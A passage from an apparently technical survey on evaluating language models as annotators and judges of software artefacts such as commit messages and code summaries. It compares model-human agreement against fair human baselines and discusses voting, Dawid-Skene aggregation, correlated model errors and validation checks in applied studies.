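This example uses the share of identical ratings instead of α to keep the arithmetic short. On every message, three of the six pairs of people agree, so people match one another 50% of the time. The model matches the median on three of the five messages, or 60%. The raw gap is −10 points, so the model seems better than a person.

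When each person is held out in turn, the three who agree on a message match the median of the others and the fourth does not. Held-out people therefore score 75% on average, and the matched gap is +15 points in people's favour. In the pairwise comparison, the model matches three people on each of the first three messages and nobody on the last two. It therefore scores 9 out of 20, or 45%, and the gap is +5 points. Only the mismatched comparison favours the model, although all the comparisons use the same ratings.

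The matched comparison still favors the model slightly, because it measures the model against the median of the whole panel but a held-out person against the median of the other members. It also needs at least four raters to work well. With three, only two remain after one is held out, and the median of two ratings is still noisy.

### The study of GPT-4 and commit messages

The commit-message ratings come from *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 400 commits, half in Python and half in Java, each with the developer's own message and one written by a language model. Six volunteers with over five years of development experience rated each message from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on how accurately it captures the change ("What") and how well it explains the reason for the change ("Why"). They rated 50 messages as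 a trial, discussed their differences and then rated the other 750 independently, without knowing whether a developer or the model had written each one.

Zeng and colleagues tried 32 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method on the 400 developer-written messages. They chose the combination in which GPT-4 received examples of good and bad messages, reasoned step by step and rated both criteria in one answer. The Spearman correlation between its ratings, averaged over three runs, and the volunteers' average ratings was 0.65 for "What" and 0.78 for "Why". Asking for reasoning helped a great deal on "Why", where the correlation was 0.64 without reasoning or examples, but didn't help on "What". Because the researchers chose the combination using the same messages, the published correlations are probably slightly too high.

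They concluded that GPT-4 could achieve human-level proficiency, because its correlations were close to those between pairs of volunteers. On "What", the pairs ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 and averaged 0.67. By the formula above, a volunteer would reach about 0.78 with the average of the other five, well above GPT-4's 0.65. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

GPT-4 still matched human ratings far better than earlier automatic measures, which compare the wording of a generated message with the developer's. The best of these, METEOR, correlated with human ratings at 0.42 on "What" and 0.20 on "Why". GPT-4 cost about $0.08 per message and finished in less than an hour work that took the volunteers six days.

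### Results with a fairer baseline

The table shows the agreement that He and colleagues found over all items.

| Criterion | Model with the panel | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.25 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.13 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.31 |
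| Python summaries: adequacy | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | +0.12 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.20 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.16 |
| Commit messages: "What" | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.17 |
| Commit messages: "Why" | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | +0.07 |

In the mismatched comparison, the models appear to beat people on "Why" and on readability. Both leads disappear when people are also compared with a pooled label, and people also do better in the pairwise comparisons. The readability gap could be due to chance, since the data set has only 124 methods.

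GPT-4 nearly matches a person on "Why" (0.75 against 0.78) but is far behind on "What" (0.41 against 0.65). Its correlation on "What" is much higher than its α, possibly because a rank correlation doesn't depend on the level of the ratings. A model that scores every message a point too high can still rank them all correctly, but every rating counts as a disagreement when calculating α.

Pooling helps more when the panel is larger and its members disagree more. It raises a held-out person's score by 0.02 to 0.06 on the summaries (three ratings each), about 0.08 on the commit messages (six ratings each), and 0.17 on readability (nine ratings each and the least agreement). A mismatched comparison is therefore most misleading when researchers have collected many ratings because the task is subjective.

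### Items on which people disagree

An overall agreement figure mixes easy items with disputed ones. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes grouping items by how much people agree and scoring the model within each group. One of its data sets has about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Over all pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority at an α of 0.72, and people agreed with one another at 0.70. The model appeared equal to people because of the disputed pairs. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, human α was 1 and the model's was 0.83, while on the most disputed 16%, human α was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37.

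On disputed items, a model needs no skill to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is 0%, while a coin toss matches each of them half the time. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, in which random labels seemed to outperform people on this measure when enough items were disputed.

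For the "Why" ratings of commit messages, He and colleagues formed three groups:

| Ratings from the six volunteers | Share of messages | GPT-4 with the panel | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At most one point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 appears to lead people by 0.24. When it is compared with a held-out person, the lead shrinks to 0.06 and is not statistically significant. In the pairwise comparison, the lead is 0.07, which is small but statistically significant.

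Some of GPT-4's remaining lead may come from how the researchers chose the disputed messages. A message counted as disputed if these particular volunteers disagreed about it, perhaps only because one of them misread it. Choosing messages this way lowers the volunteers' agreement but not the model's, because the model's ratings played no part in the choice. To separate this effect from any real lead, He and colleagues split the volunteers into two groups of three, used one group to pick the disputed messages and the other to supply the ratings, and averaged the result over all 20 possible splits. GPT-4's lead was then 0.03, which means it was about as close to the panel on these messages as one developer would be. On "What", it remained behind on disputed messages too, at 0.15 against 0.34.

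The code summaries have too few ratings for such a split, and the model's apparent lead on them was larger. On the few summaries whose adequacy all three people rated differently, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43 in both Java and Python. To check this lead, He and colleagues held out one of the three raters, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out person in the model's place. The held-out person led the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same two people on the same summaries by only 0.26 and 0.30. The held-out person was an ordinary rater like the other two, so leads of this size reflect only how the summaries were selected.

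### Newer models and groups of agents

He and colleagues ran three newer models on the same items. They also tested two *multi-agent methods*, which combine several ratings from a language model. In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate a common score. SE-Jury applies several judging strategies and merges the results. Both ran on the small model GPT-5.4-mini because larger models would have been too expensive. The table shows how closely each model and method agreed with the panel's median.

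| Rater | "What" | "Why" | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out person | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Model from the original study | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

The newer models brought no consistent gain. All three did better than GPT-4 on "What", but worse than GPT-4 on "Why" and worse than Mistral Large on readability. On the conciseness of Java summaries, they scored between −0.01 and 0.24, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo. None of the newer models or methods beat the original model on more than four of the nine criteria.

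These results show the effect of changing only the model. He and colleagues reused the published prompts word for word, including a commit-message prompt originally chosen because it suited GPT-4. A prompt written for a newer model and checked on messages outside the test set might do better.

On readability, neither multi-agent method differed significantly from a held-out person. Both fell far behind on "Why", so a method that works for one criterion can fail on another. The multi-agent design may not explain the readability result, since GPT-5.4-mini alone did nearly as well on that criterion, as measured by the single score that He and colleagues propose for ranking models.

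### Human-Ceiling Agreement

That score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), is 0 for a random rater and 1 for a typical person. It needs no pooled label and no groups. For each item, it uses three average distances on the rating scale:

- C is the distance between two people.
- D is the distance between the model and a person.
- R is the expected distance between a person and a random rater, who ignores the item and picks each rating as often as people do overall.

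Each item has the weight w = R − C, or 0 if that is negative. The score is

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

An item gets more weight when people agree on it much better than chance. If three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5, their ratings differ by 2.67 points on average. When all five ratings are equally common, a rating drawn at random would differ from theirs by 1.73 points on average. The three people therefore agree less than chance would predict, and the item gets no weight. On "Why", the disputed messages make up 50% of the items but 17% of the weight.

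In the five-message example, people are 0.5 points apart on every message. On message 5, a random rater would be 1.775 points away from people on average, which gives a weight of 1.275. The model is 1.75 points away, barely closer than the random rater. The model does well on the first three messages, and its overall HCA is 0.73.

A model that gave the median rating on all five messages would score 1.24. Its ratings would be closer to each person's than the people's ratings are to one another, because the median is never an outlier. A score above 1 therefore means that a model's ratings are close to the middle of the panel, not that its judgement is better than a person's.

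On commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest HCA for "What" (0.79). QwQ-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, has the highest for "Why" (0.91, against 0.87 for GPT-4). On readability, GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 even though its α with the panel is less than half that of a held-out person. People agree so little about readability that the random rater and the typical person are close together, and most models' intervals overlap. To flag such cases, He and colleagues divide the average weight by the average distance between people. This ratio is 2.30 for the adequacy of Java summaries but 0.19 for readability, which is too low to rank the models.

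### One rater at a time or a pooled label

The matched and pairwise comparisons are both fair. The matched comparison measures how well a model predicts the view of a panel, while the pairwise comparison measures how well it agrees with a person picked at random. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue for scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, unless every item has a right answer and all errors are equally harmful.

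Comparing a model with a panel's majority vote can distort how well it appears to agree with people. Suppose that 60% of developers would call each commit message in a set clear, and that a model labels every message "clear". The model agrees with a random developer 60% of the time. It scores about 65% against the majority vote of three developers, and its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though 40% of developers still disagree with each label.

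The argument is weaker for labels that have a right answer. Whether a commit repairs a defect is largely a matter of fact, and a vote among several careful people is more likely to be right than one person's label. But Resnick and colleagues show that even then, no panel size guarantees that two models will rank in the same order against the panel's labels as against the true ones, because a model may make the same mistakes as the panel.

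They also propose expressing a model's performance as an equivalent number of human raters. Researchers form panels of one, two, three or more raters, score each panel's combined label against a person outside it, and find the panel size at which the panel begins to outperform the model. In their illustration, a model is equivalent to 1.96 people, so it does about as well as a panel that assigns two people to nearly every item. A researcher deciding whether to pay for a second annotator can use this number more easily than a difference in α.

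A team with only two annotators can make the pairwise comparison if it keeps the labels each annotator assigned before the discussion. The *alternative annotator test*, which formally tests whether a model may replace a person, also requires individual labels.

### Why quality ratings may differ from categories

Models came close to the human level on commit categories, even in one-to-one comparisons, but fell short on most of these quality ratings. One likely reason is that a codebook can settle more disputes about categories than about ratings. In 14 yes-or-no political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and the more capable models. It is harder to write a rule that separates a 2 from a 3 for how well a message explains a change. Elangovan and colleagues similarly distinguish questions of perception,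 such as how readable a text is, from questions such as whether one sentence follows from another.

Rating scales also allow raters to favour some options over others. Llama 3 avoided the middle options in the benchmark of ten tasks, while Mistral Large 2 avoided the extremes when Elangovan and colleagues had it rate the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. A model can give better summaries higher scores and still not match the scores people give. Yes-or-no criteria, such as those Wan and colleagues used, avoid this problem, which may be one reason their three developers agreed so well.

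Different groups of people may mean different things by quality. Five crowdworkers also rated the news summaries that Narayanan analysed, and they received the same instructions as the three experts. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did.

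Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the rest of the panel, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which program had written the summary, while the experts' ratings differed clearly between programs. The reason is unknown, and the procedures also differed, because the experts could see one another's scores before a second round. The readability ratings in the re-analysis likewise came from a single group, nine computer science students, and a model that matched them perfectly might still poorly predict what experienced developers find readable.

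## Combining several models' labels and breaking ties

Researchers can avoid relying on a single answer by asking several models, or one model several times, and combining the labels. The idea comes from human coding, where coders resolve conflicting labels by vote or discussion. Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

### Voting rules and split votes

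Any rule for combining labels has to cover cases where three models give three different labels or an even number of models split equally.

| Rule | Three models give three labels | Two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No winner | No winner |
| Weighted vote | The model with the largest weight decides | The same model decides every time |
| Designated tie-breaker | The tie-breaker's label stands, or a person decides | An extra model casts the deciding vote |
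| Undecided class | The item gets no label | The item gets no label |
| Referral | A person decides | A person decides |
| Dawid-Skene aggregation | The most probable label wins, given each model's error rates | The same, but the error rates need outside information |

An odd number of voters rules out ties only if there are two categories. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models sort sentence pairs into three categories, and up to 1.1% of the pairs still ended in a tie. Kohli broke the ties with a hash, which picks a winner more or less at random but gives the same result on every run. The eleven-model protocol in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) picks the tied label that comes first alphabetically. This is just as repeatable, but it favours labels early in the alphabet. Among the four maintenance categories, "adaptive"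 would win every tie it was in and "preventive" would win none.

Rahman and colleagues left three-way splits undecided. As a check, they also tried breaking them with the label from the model that agreed best with the human labels. The choice made little difference because only three of their 618 labelled commits split three ways.

A weighted vote gives better models more weight, and researchers estimate the weights on items they do not use for scoring. When three models are about equally good, weighting rarely changes the outcome, because any two models outweigh the third. The models in the commit study were about equally good, so weighting could change the outcome only for those three commits.

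With two models, every disagreement is a tie, and a weighted vote always sides with the better model, so the other model's labels never change the result. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used two open-weight models to label 35,278 code comments in which developers mention AI tools. The models disagreed about which task the AI had helped with on 33% of the comments, and about what kind of help it gave on 43%.

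Using a third model only to break ties takes fewer labels than having three models label every item. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two models label pieces of code and used a third only when the first two disagreed. With two categories, this gives the same labels as a majority vote of all three. With more categories, all three models may choose different labels, and Yuan and colleagues sent those items to a person. People also reviewed items on which two of the three models agreed but confidence was low.

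### Dawid-Skene aggregation

A majority vote treats every voter alike. Dawid-Skene aggregation instead estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, so it can learn, for example, that one model calls too many commits fixes. It does this without knowing the true labels:

1. Give each item a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true, and count how common each category is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of that category.
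3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each category.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For three annotators who give an item the labels a, b and c, the probability in step 3 is

P(true category is k) ∝ π(k) × A(k,a) × B(k,b) × C(k,c)

where π(k) is the share of items in category k, and A(k,a) is how often annotator A gives the label a to items of that category. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

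Suppose models A, B and C label 100 commits "fix" or "not fix":

| A | B | C | Commits | Majority vote | Probability of "fix" after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fix | fix | fix | 31 | fix | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| fix | fix | not | 4 | fix | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| fix | not | fix | 4 | fix | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| not | fix | fix | 11 | fix | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| fix | not | not | 1 | not fix | 0.33 | 0.43 |
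| not | fix | not | 14 | not fix | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| not | not | fix | 14 | not fix | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| not | not | not | 21 | not fix | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The majority vote labels 50 of the 100 commits as fixes. Measured against that vote, A finds 39 of the 50 fixes (78%) and raises one false alarm among the other 50 commits (2%). B and C each find 46 fixes (92%) but also raise 14 false alarms each (28%).

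Only B and C label 11 of the commits as fixes. The probability that a commit is a fix and receives these labels is 0.5 × 0.22 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.093, since A must miss it and B and C must both detect it. The probability that it is not a fix and receives these labels is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.038, since A must be right and B and C must both raise a false alarm. Given these labels, the probability of a fix is therefore 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.038) = 0.71.

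Because that probability is below 1, the next round counts these commits partly as false alarms by B and C. This lowers both models' estimated reliability, which lowers the probability further. It falls below one half in the fifth round and settles at 0.18. By then, the method estimates that A finds 94% of fixes with 3% false alarms, while B and C find 89% with 40% false alarms. Its labels differ from the majority vote on 11 commits, and its estimate of the share of fixes is 41% instead of 50%.

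The calculation assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. If B and C each mislabel 40% of non-fixes as fixes, they will both mislabel about 16% by chance, which accounts for nine of the 11 commits. But the same labels could arise if A had missed all 11 fixes. The choice between these explanations depends on the independence assumption, which only a person who reads the commits can check.

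With two annotators, the labels alone aren't enough to estimate all the error rates. Al Mujahid and colleagues therefore started from 400 human labels and built in the assumption that the models are right more often than not. On 100 other comments, the combined labels agreed with the human ones at an AC1 of 0.70 for the task and 0.81 for the kind of help. One would need each model's own score on those comments to tell how much the aggregation contributed.

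Al Mujahid and colleagues' category shares are a reason for caution. Improving existing code made up 5% of identifiable tasks in the hand-labelled sample but 16% in the full data, while bug fixing made up 6.5% in the sample and 1.5% in the full data. Differences this large are more likely to come from the labelling, because the sample was drawn at random from the same comments. Al Mujahid and colleagues instead interpret them as information about developers.

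### When voters make the same mistakes

Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they all err on the same items, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single rater. If they share one judgement on 40% of items and err independently on the rest, the majority is right on 85.8%.

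Shared errors also distort Dawid-Skene aggregation. If models B and C always give the same label, they always form the majority. The first round estimates both their error rates as zero, and no later round can change that, even if A was right every time it disagreed with them.

In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene scored six to seven percentage points higher than a majority vote, but the annotators were simulated and voted independently. With Kohli's nine real models, Dawid-Skene scored lower than the majority vote on one data set (70.7% against 72.0%) and higher on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

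Sources give conflicting advice on when to use Dawid-Skene. Imran and Zaman recommend a majority vote if the models agree well and Dawid-Skene if they don't. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests Dawid-Skene for a κ below 0.4. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* recommends a simple vote instead for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. Low agreement may mean that the models have different biases, which Dawid-Skene can correct. It may also mean that they can't do the task, in which case no way of combining their labels will help.

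### How often language models err together

The commit study closely matches the example of three raters. Each model gave the first author's label on about 80% of the 618 commits. If their errors had been independent, at least two models would have matched that label on nearly 90% of commits, but the majority vote matched it on only 81%. All three models differed from the human label on at least 82 commits, so no rule that picks one of their labels could have matched more than 87% of the human labels. Independent errors would have produced only about five such commits.

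Some of these shared errors are probably the first author's own, since three models that are right will all seem wrong if the human label is wrong. Kohli's study is less exposed to this problem, because 100 people had labelled each sentence pair. The task was again to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

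n(effective) = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of voters and r the average correlation between their errors. For nine models, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many models a researcher adds, the number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, unless the new ones err more independently.

The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, independent voters with the same error rates reached 94%. Ambiguous items explain only part of the shortfall, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

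More capable models may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 95%.

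### Mixing model families

Models from different developers err only slightly more independently than models from the same developer. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models had an average correlation of about 0.44 when the models shared a developer and 0.39 when they didn't. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. Chen also found small differences between same-developer and different-developer pairs, 0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on another.

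A lower correlation may not make much practical difference. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err on 10% of items, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of items both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues observed the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate model is therefore usually better to add than one from a different company.

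Voting did better in other studies. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) labelled social media posts about US elections and found that a vote of three models generally agreed better with human consensus, particularly when the models came from different families. In the political science tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, agreement with individual people was 0.07 higher in α for a vote across models than for the average model.

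Much of the conflict comes from what the vote is compared with. A vote usually beats the average model because it dilutes the influence of weak models, but it often does worse than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Finding the best model takes human labels, so a researcher who has a validation sample can often use one model and save the cost of running the others. Without such a sample, a vote offers some protection against picking a poor model.

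### Agreement without correctness

When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models had made errors independently, they would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Models can agree because they have all recognised the right category or because they have all misread a codebook rule in the same way.

In *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), a study of 10,134 issue reports, four other models relabelled a random sample and agreed with the original classifier at κ between 0.71 and 0.81. The paper takes this as evidence that the labels are reliable, meaning that other models would give much the same ones, but not that they are accurate by human standards.

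Agreement among repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence, because the model's biases affect every run. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 runs of GPT-4.1, an older model, on each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

*CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) used one open-weight model to judge, five times each, whether 4.2 million AI responses had done what the user asked. People labelled 450 of the responses. The majority label from the five runs matched the human label on 82.4% of these, and the label from a single run matched on 83.3%, so voting did not improve agreement. When all five runs agreed, their label matched the human one 92.0% of the time, but only because this excluded the hard cases.

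The five runs unanimously flagged 1.28% of the responses as failures and split on another 3.97%. Even when only one run flagged a response, people judged it a failure 55% of the time, so the split responses probably include more failures than the unanimously flagged ones. Leaving split items undecided can therefore remove most of a rare category from the data, even if it affects few items overall.

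### The industrial pipeline at MSR 2026

*A Blueprint for Trustworthy Code Annotation at Scale*, an industry talk in the MSR (2026) programme, describes a system for labelling commits from Kotlin and Android projects. The first stage filters candidates from over 75,000 industrial commits. In the second, several language models, each with more than 20 billion parameters, reason step by step and produce a consensus label. The abstract reports 86.84% "unanimous agreement between our LLM consensus and senior human experts".

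This figure compares the models' combined label with the experts' judgement. It is not the share of commits on which all the models agreed, although the word "unanimous" could suggest otherwise. The 75,000 commits are the pool before filtering, not the number that experts checked. The abstract doesn't give that number or specify whether commits without a consensus count as failures or are excluded. If they are excluded, the figure covers only the easier commits and is close to the 86.0% that Rahman and colleagues found for unanimous labels.

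The precision of the 86.84% figure depends on the sample size. A match on 33 of 38 commits would give a 95% interval from 73% to 94%, while a match on 330 of 380 would give one from 83% to 90%. The abstract also omits the categories and κ. With two equally common categories, 86.84% corresponds to a κ of about 0.74, but if nine in ten commits belonged to one category, κ would be about 0.27. The result suggests that such a pipeline can work in a company, but the abstract gives too little detail to compare it with other studies.

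### When to send split items to people

Human checking is more efficient when it focuses on items that models label differently. In the commit study, a person would change about one label for every two commits read where the models disagreed, but only about one for every seven where they were unanimous. At two minutes per commit, each changed label takes about four minutes in the first group and 14 in the second.

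Yuan and colleagues tested referral on code from 277 programming languages. When the models sorted code into five fixed categories, a third of the items went to people. The labels the models settled themselves were 91.5% accurate, and overall accuracy was 94%. The best single model scored 85.7%. If people had instead reviewed a random third of its labels and made no mistakes, overall accuracy would have been about 90%, so choosing items by disagreement added roughly four points. The margins of error are wide, at nearly nine points for overall accuracy.

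Referral saved much less work when the models had to invent new categories. People reviewed 67% of the items, and the labels they did not review were only 83.6% accurate. In such cases, it may be better to improve the codebook or have people label everything. Yuan and colleagues also showed reviewers the models' answers and reasoning, which can sway their judgement. Reviewers avoid this if they label each item before seeing the models' answers.

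Referral is most worthwhile when each label matters, as when researchers trace individual bug fixes, or when the split items are likely to belong to a rare category. If a study needs only the overall share of each category, the time may be better spent on a random sample of all items, which also includes mistakes on which every model agrees.

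## Validation checks inside applied studies, and whether they can be repeated

Most researchers who label data with a model do so to answer another question, such as how developers use AI tools or what reviewers comment on. Typically, a model labels thousands of items, people label a few hundred of them, and the paper reports how well the two sets of labels match. These checks vary widely in design, and a poorly designed one can produce a very high score.

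### Five studies and their checks

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,416 comments that automatic review tools had left on pull requests written by AI agents. GPT-5.1 sorted each comment by topic, style and civility, and scored its relevance, clarity and conciseness from 1 to 10. Two of the researchers labelled a random 200 comments, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's κ with the human labels was 0.86 for topic, 0.89 for style and 1.0 for civility. For the three scores, α was between 0.87 and 0.95.

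Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found much lower agreement in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*. They rated what developers had asked ChatGPT in 265 conversations linked from pull requests. Each request received 0, 1 or 2 points for context (whether it includes code or error messages), specificity (whether it defines the task) and verification (whether it gives a way to check the answer). On 80 of these requests, ChatGPT's weighted κ with the human consensus was 0.53 for context, 0.43 for specificity and 0.32 for verification.

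Two other studies labelled far more data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Models labelled the purpose of each of the developers' 229,000 prompts and whether the developer was objecting to the agent's work ("pushback"). Saghi and colleagues had a model sort 4,790 research papers by the problem they study, and the 1,939 papers about AI by their stance towards it.

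An earlier study, *Leveraging GPT-like LLMs to Automate Issue Labeling* (Colavito, Lanubile and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 on 200 issue reports. The model labelled each one as a bug, feature request, question or documentation issue. It did nearly as well as a smaller model trained on 200 other hand-labelled issues, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.83.

| Study and label | Items people checked | People with one another | Model with people |
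|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima and colleagues: topic, style, civility | 200 | Not reported | κ = 0.86 to 1.0 |
| Sserunjogi and colleagues: three scores | 80 | Weighted κ = −0.57 to 0.56, by subgroup | Weighted κ = 0.32 to 0.53 |
| Saghi and colleagues: problem studied | 88 | κ = 0.62 | κ = 0.64 and 0.80 |
| Saghi and colleagues: stance | 88 | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.59 and 0.68 |
| Baumann and colleagues: purpose of prompt | 100 | 76% (κ = 0.71) | 76% |
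| Baumann and colleagues: pushback | 100 | 89% (κ = 0.83) | 67% |
| Colavito and colleagues: issue type | 200 | κ = 0.74 | κ = 0.50 to 0.72 |

### A baseline from people who have not seen the answer

Fatima and colleagues report the highest figures but no human baseline, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 did better or worse than a second person would have. The α of 0.95 for conciseness is especially surprising, because people rating the conciseness of code summaries in the ten-task benchmark reached only 0.24 with one another.

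Easy data may explain part of the difference. More than half of the comments fell into the category "other", which includes configuration feedback and status messages. The average conciseness score in this category is above 9. If people and the model both give such messages high scores and long comments low ones, α will be high. Another possible explanation is that the annotators saw the model's scores. The paper describes their work as independent, but this may only mean independent of each other.

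The check by Saghi and colleagues gave lower figures but is more informative. Two people coded the same 88 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They agreed at κ = 0.62 (95% interval roughly 0.51 to 0.73) on which of 22 problems a paper studied. The model agreed with one person at 0.80 and the other at 0.64, so it did at least as well as a second person. On stance, it did about as well as a second person or slightly worse.

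This comparison covers only part of what the study measured. All 88 papers are about AI, but the model also sorted 2,851 papers that are not. One of the main findings, that 92.6% of AI papers since 2023 return to problems the field already studied, depends on a label that the two coders did not check. Saghi and colleagues advise caution for such labels. They also compared the model's labels with 350 human-coded cases and report a single κ of 0.72.

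The same paper analyses 656 survey answers that only the model coded. When the model recoded 150 of them as a check, it repeated its first label for 147 (κ = 0.98). Saghi and colleagues call this an optimistic estimate of the model's consistency and do not treat it as evidence of accuracy.

Sserunjogi and colleagues hid the model's scores from their two annotators until all disagreements were settled. But they report human agreement only for four subgroups, defined by what happened to the pull request. In the subgroup of 13 pull requests that were closed without being accepted, the annotators' κ for specificity was −0.57, worse than chance, while the model's κ with their eventual consensus was 0.58. The researchers attribute the unstable figures to small subgroups and lopsided scores, yet they used the model to score specificity for all closed pull requests. The annotators' consensus is a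 poor basis for this because they initially disagreed so much.

### Errors in each category

Sserunjogi and colleagues show most clearly how a model errs. Of their three scores, context had the highest κ but also the largest bias, with the model scoring it 0.45 points too low on average. Based on the published averages, the context errors total 38 points across the 80 requests, 37 of them from scores that were too low. For verification, which had the lowest κ, scores that were too low account for 15 points of error and scores that were too high for 12, so the average was almost right.

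A rule based only on κ would have assigned context to the model first, but the researchers had people score it in every subgroup. They used the model for only three of the twelve combinations of score and subgroup, or 22% of all the scores in the study. The check saved little labour, but it kept a systematic error out of the analysis.

A perfect κ can also rest on very little evidence. GPT-5.1 labelled 99.8% of the review comments civil. At that rate, a random sample of 200 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no uncivil comments. In that case, raw and chance agreement are both 1, and κ is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. If the sample did contain uncivil comments, there were probably only one or two. Either way, the check doesn't show whether the model can recognise incivility. Comments about logging are also scarce, with about three expected in the sample.

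Choosing items by their provisional label would help here, as with other rare categories. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how language models audit code when given notes from an analysis program, some of them false. They used a keyword rule to identify answers in which the model disputed a note. To test the rule, they drew 40 answers that it had flagged and 40 that it had not, then weighted the results by how often the rule flags an answer overall. Two language models labelled all 80 answers, but a person labelled only 20, which is too few to establish much. If the person and the rule had agreed on 18 of the 20, the 95% interval for their agreement would run from 68% to 99%.

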